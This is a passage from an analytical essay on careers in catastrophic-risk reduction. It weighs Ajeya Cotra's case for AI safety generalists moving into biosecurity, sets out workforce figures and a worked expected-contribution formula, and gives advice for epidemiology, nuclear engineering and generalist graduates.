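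Her reason is that biology offers plenty of fairly straightforward work that could remove a large part of the risk, while such work is much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research. Her examples from biology are detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing sterilisation technology. She suggests helping her colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity team start and expand organisations in these areas.

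Cotra says the switch should appeal most to people who find it hard to tell whether their AI work is doing any good. It should also suit people with a background in physics, materials science or mechanical engineering, and anyone who wants technical problems with clear feedback but isn't suited to machine-learning research. She says that biology is not her field and that she relies partly on Snyder-Beattie's view of how large the risk is.

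Cotra thought her 1–3% included disasters in which people use AI to design or release a pathogen, by accident or on purpose, but excluded a rogue AI using a pathogen to seize power. Better biological defences would also help against a rogue AI's pathogen, so her comparison slightly understates the case for working on them. Her figures already allow for the possibility that superintelligent AI arrives soon.

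The same reader objected that comparing chances of extinction leaves out much of what is at stake in AI, which could also cause extreme suffering or help a small group seize power, and that work on AI could make a good future better. Cotra agreed that someone who is moved by these concerns and well suited to working on them has a much stronger reason to stay in AI. But she thinks most generalists in the field work on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, and that the comparison with biology is fair for them.

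One reader raised a more basic objection. They saw little evidence that biology poses an existential risk at all, and had struggled to get anyone to name a plausible threat. The reply was mirror life, which is a concrete answer, although a sceptic could fairly say it is still hypothetical.

Cotra's argument does not depend on a staff shortage. She mentions no vacancies, and hiring all 2,537 epidemiologists that state health departments wanted would leave most of the work she describes undone. She is also writing to people who already have jobs in AI safety. Her advice may be right for someone who has run an organisation's operations for three years, but it may not be much use to a graduate whom nobody has hired yet.

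#### What changes with the boundary

Whether AI safety or biology looks more neglected depends on which workers are counted. State health departments alone employed 5,706 epidemiologists in 2024, about five times the 1,100 people in AI safety, so AI safety looks more neglected on that comparison. But AI safety has about seven times as many people as catastrophe-focused biology when only Bakerlee's 160 specialists are counted. If the highest estimate for catastrophe-focused biology, around 1,000 people, is right, the two fields are nearly the same size.

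Neglect also depends on how many people a problem deserves. One rule of thumb is that each doubling of the workforce removes about the same share of a risk. The value of one more person is then roughly proportional to:

size of the risk × tractability ÷ people already working on it

At the middle of Cotra's ranges, AI has a 25% risk and 1,100 people working on it, or about 0.023 percentage points of risk per person. Biology has a 2% risk and 160 people, or 0.0125 points per person. If the two problems were equally tractable, meaning that each doubling of the workforce removed the same share of the risk, an extra person would do about 1.8 times as much good in AI, even though AI already has about seven times as many people.

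| Who counts as working on biology | People | How many times as tractable biology must be for an extra person to do equal good |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in existential biological risk | 160 | 1.8 |
| High estimate for catastrophe-focused work | 1,000 | 11 |
| All state epidemiologists | 5,706 | 65 |

The required ratio also depends on the risk estimates. With 160 specialists, it varies from about 1 to more than 4 across Cotra's ranges. A reader who thinks AI is less dangerous than she does would get lower figures throughout.

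On her own estimates, the small number of people in biology isn't quite enough to justify a switch, so the case also depends on her claim about straightforward work. That may well be enough for a generalist, because she compares what that person could achieve in biology with what they could achieve in AI, not with what the average AI safety researcher achieves. Someone who can get a respirator factory built but can only write another policy memo about AI could easily be twice as useful in biology.

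Of the two extremes in the table, counting epidemiologists as full specialists exaggerates how well biology is covered, while leaving them out ignores whatever they contribute. If the average state epidemiologist had an overlap weight of 0.02, the 5,706 would be equivalent to 114 specialists. Because the broad field is so large, even this small weight would raise the total from 160 to 274 and the required ratio from 1.8 to about 3.1.

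### The fields side by side

The table uses the best available figure for each measure. Where only a related figure exists, the cell reads "unknown", followed by the related figure in brackets.

| Field | People employed | Need gap | Entry-level openings a year | Applicants per opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health (US state and local departments) | About 200,000 FTEs before COVID-19 | 80,000 FTEs | Unknown | Unknown |
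| Epidemiology (US state departments only) | 5,706 in 2024 | 2,537 | Unknown (685 posts at all levels in early 2024) | Unknown |
| Nuclear engineering (US) | 16,600 in 2025 | Unknown (about 15,400 if the country builds 200 GW) | Unknown (about 800 openings at all levels) | Unknown |
| Catastrophe-focused biology (worldwide) | 200–1,000 FTEs, including about 160 full-time specialists in existential risk | Unknown | Unknown (44 adverts in 2025 for biosecurity as a whole) | Unknown (11 and 120 per place at two fellowships) |
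| Nuclear-war work (worldwide) | 280–1,600 FTEs, mostly guesswork | Unknown | Perhaps 7–35 outside government, including fellowships | Unknown (41 applications per grant in one round) |
| AI safety (worldwide) | About 1,100 FTEs in 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (17 applicants per offer at MATS) |

The table gives need gaps but no applicant figures for the broad fields, and some applicant figures but no need gaps for the specialist fields. Someone who says that AI safety is oversubscribed and public health is short of staff is therefore comparing applicant numbers in one field with need in the other. Both statements can be true without showing that it is easier to get a job in public health, although it quite possibly is.

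Comparable figures for two specialist fields don't clearly support the argument either. MATS had 17 applicants per offer, between the ratios for the two biosecurity fellowships, but the programmes differ too much to rank AI safety and biosecurity by how competitive they are.

A need gap for AI safety would be easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Someone who thinks that superintelligent AI is five years away and that nobody knows how to control it might say the field needs 10,000 people, leaving a gap of about 8,900. Someone who expects slow progress might say the field already has enough people. A gap of 8,900 would be larger than the field's entire present workforce, but estimating it would not create any jobs.

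### A comparison with invented numbers

An applicant can do without most of the table if she can make rough guesses about particular posts. Adding the chance of being hired to the rule in the previous section gives:

expected contribution = chance of getting the post × (1 − replaceability) × overlap weight

The result is measured in catastrophe-focused jobs, so a score of 1 would mean she was certain to get one that nobody else could have filled.

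| Post | Chance of getting it | 1 − replaceability | Overlap weight | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe-focused biology | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.004 |
| Epidemiology | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

In this example the epidemiology post scores higher, even though a year in it reduces catastrophic risk only a fiftieth as much as a year in the focused job. The applicant is 25 times as likely to get the epidemiology post, and she is less likely to displace someone just as good.

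The two posts are equal when the epidemiology post's overlap weight is 0.004 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7), or about 1.1%. The focused post becomes the better choice if the epidemiology post is mainly about diabetes and its weight is 1%. The same is true if the chance of getting the focused post is 4% instead of 2%, a difference few applicants could detect.

The chance of getting a post and its replaceability are hard to estimate separately. If her chance is 2% because 50 equally good people have applied, replaceability is close to 100% and the focused post is worth almost nothing. Replaceability could be low, though, if her chance is 2% because the employer wants a rare combination of skills that she might have. The invented figure of 80% for replaceability lies between these cases.

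The formula also leaves out the option of applying for both jobs. Suppose she would take the focused job if she got it, and otherwise the epidemiology job if she got that. Her total is then 0.004 + 0.98 × 0.007, or about 0.011, which is higher than for either application alone. If she gets both offers, her chance of being hired no longer matters, and the focused job is worth 0.2 against 0.014 for the other. A low chance of success is therefore a good reason not to spend four years training for one particular post, but a poor reason to skip an application that takes an afternoon.

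Sending more applications helps, but less than it would if the chances were independent, because employers tend to like and dislike the same things. Ten independent chances of 2% would give her an 18% chance of at least one offer. If SPAR's applicants had had the same independent chance with every project, about half of those who applied to eight would have got in. Of those who sent six to ten applications, 33% actually did.

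Other omissions could change the result:

- The score covers catastrophic risk only. A good tuberculosis programme saves lives every year, and the formula gives no credit for that.
- It covers one job and ignores the next. A supervised first post may be worth taking for the skills it teaches, even with a low weight.
- It leaves out what happens to the runner-up, who may go on to do something equally useful or may leave the field.
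- It leaves out the cost of qualifying, which for an epidemiologist usually includes a master's degree.
- It assumes that focused jobs in different fields are equally valuable. Someone who thinks a year of AI safety work is worth 1.8 years of focused biology has to multiply every AI safety score by 1.8.

Because the inputs are guesses, a score of 0.007 isn't meaningfully better than one of 0.004, but a tenfold difference is worth taking seriously. The formula is probably most useful for finding the guess that matters most, which the applicant can try to check by talking to someone who does the job.

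### A public health graduate

Health department vacancies matter more to new graduates with a master's degree in epidemiology than to any other newcomers, because these graduates already have the required qualification, but the need gap of 80,000 is of no use to them.

Choosing between vacancies may matter more for her than choosing between general and focused work. For instance, she might have a 50% chance of getting a diabetes post with a replaceability of 30% and an overlap weight of 0.01, which gives a score of 0.0035. Competition is stiffer for a post in respiratory disease surveillance, so she might have a 25% chance of getting it, with a replaceability of 50% and an overlap weight of 0.1. Its score is 0.0125, more than three times as high.

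If her main aim is to reduce catastrophic risk, she should probably start with vacancies in respiratory disease, wastewater surveillance and genomics, and learn enough about data systems to compete for informatics posts. She can apply for focused jobs and fellowships at the same time. MATS (2026) has added a biosecurity track for its autumn cohort and plans to run three cohorts a year, so missing one deadline would delay her by a few months.

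If no such post turns up, she may still have good reasons to take the diabetes job, including the patients it helps.

### A nuclear engineering graduate

An American with a bachelor's degree in nuclear engineering has decent prospects at a power company. But a job in reactor operations has an overlap weight of about zero for preventing nuclear war, so it scores about zero no matter how easy it is to get or how short of staff the plant is. The graduate may still want the job for its salary or because they care about low-carbon electricity.

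His degree is more useful in safeguards and verification. Suppose he has a 5% chance of a post developing inspection equipment at a national laboratory, with a replaceability of 60% and an overlap weight of 0.3 relative to arms control between the nuclear powers, which scores 0.006. An arms control institute might be a 1% chance with a replaceability of 90% and a weight of 1, which scores 0.001. On these guesses the laboratory is the better target, because it needs his technical training, while many applicants with other degrees could do the institute's work.

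The NNSA's graduate fellowship is a realistic way into the field, but he should ask which office a placement is in before treating it as nuclear risk work. A graduate without American citizenship would probably have to apply to institutes, universities or his own government, where there are fewer openings and the guesses above don't apply.

He also has options outside nuclear work, though the name of his degree might not suggest them. Cotra singles out physics and engineering as good preparation for biosecurity, which needs people to design respirators and air-cleaning systems. Anthropic reports that people from physics, mathematics and other quantitative subjects have been successful safety fellows. If he cares about global catastrophes in general, the shortage of reactor staff is no reason to consider only nuclear employers.

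### A generalist whom AI safety programmes have rejected

The third newcomer has a history degree, has run a student society, and has been rejected by four AI safety fellowships. The career argument seems to fit him well, because he has experienced the competition for AI safety places and has heard that biosecurity is short of people.

Rejection from MATS is limited evidence of how well an applicant would have done. MATS (2026) compared the information in applications with the ratings that mentors later gave to fellows. In three cohorts, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. A timed coding test predicted who would get in but had almost no relationship with how well they did afterwards. This evidence covers only people whom MATS accepted, who were probably more alike than the whole pool of applicants, so it can't show that the rejected people would have done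 well. But it suggests that the programme was often choosing between people it couldn't reliably tell apart.

He may also have applied to the wrong programmes. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post, sorts programmes by how much experience they suit and by whether they train technical researchers, policy people or generalists. It puts MATS and Anthropic's fellowship at the most competitive stage of technical research, and SPAR a stage earlier. The post describes these placements as somewhat "vibes based", but the distinction is useful because a rejection from a research fellowship is very little evidence about whether someone with no research experience can run a conference.

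Most public health vacancies are closed to him. Without a master's degree, he has almost no chance of getting an epidemiology post, so the score is close to zero however large the need gap is. He could take the degree, but he would then be applying in two years, when hiring will depend on federal budgets that have not yet been passed.

Focused biosecurity is a better possibility, since some of its jobs require no biology or technical degree, as was the case for the operations coordinator post at the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. But small biosecurity organisations also have little time to train people, and he would be competing with the experienced AI safety generalists whom Cotra is encouraging to switch. If employers have been turning him down for lack of experience, he will probably face the same objection in biology.

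AI safety may still be short of the kind of worker he could become. Its employers have trouble finding good operations staff, and MATS's autumn cohort introduced a track for founders and fieldbuilders alongside the one for biosecurity. A couple of years managing budgets, contracts and hiring at an ordinary company or charity would make him a stronger candidate in either field. In the meantime he can apply to both and join the first employer willing to supervise him, since the shortage figures aren't enough to choose between the fields.
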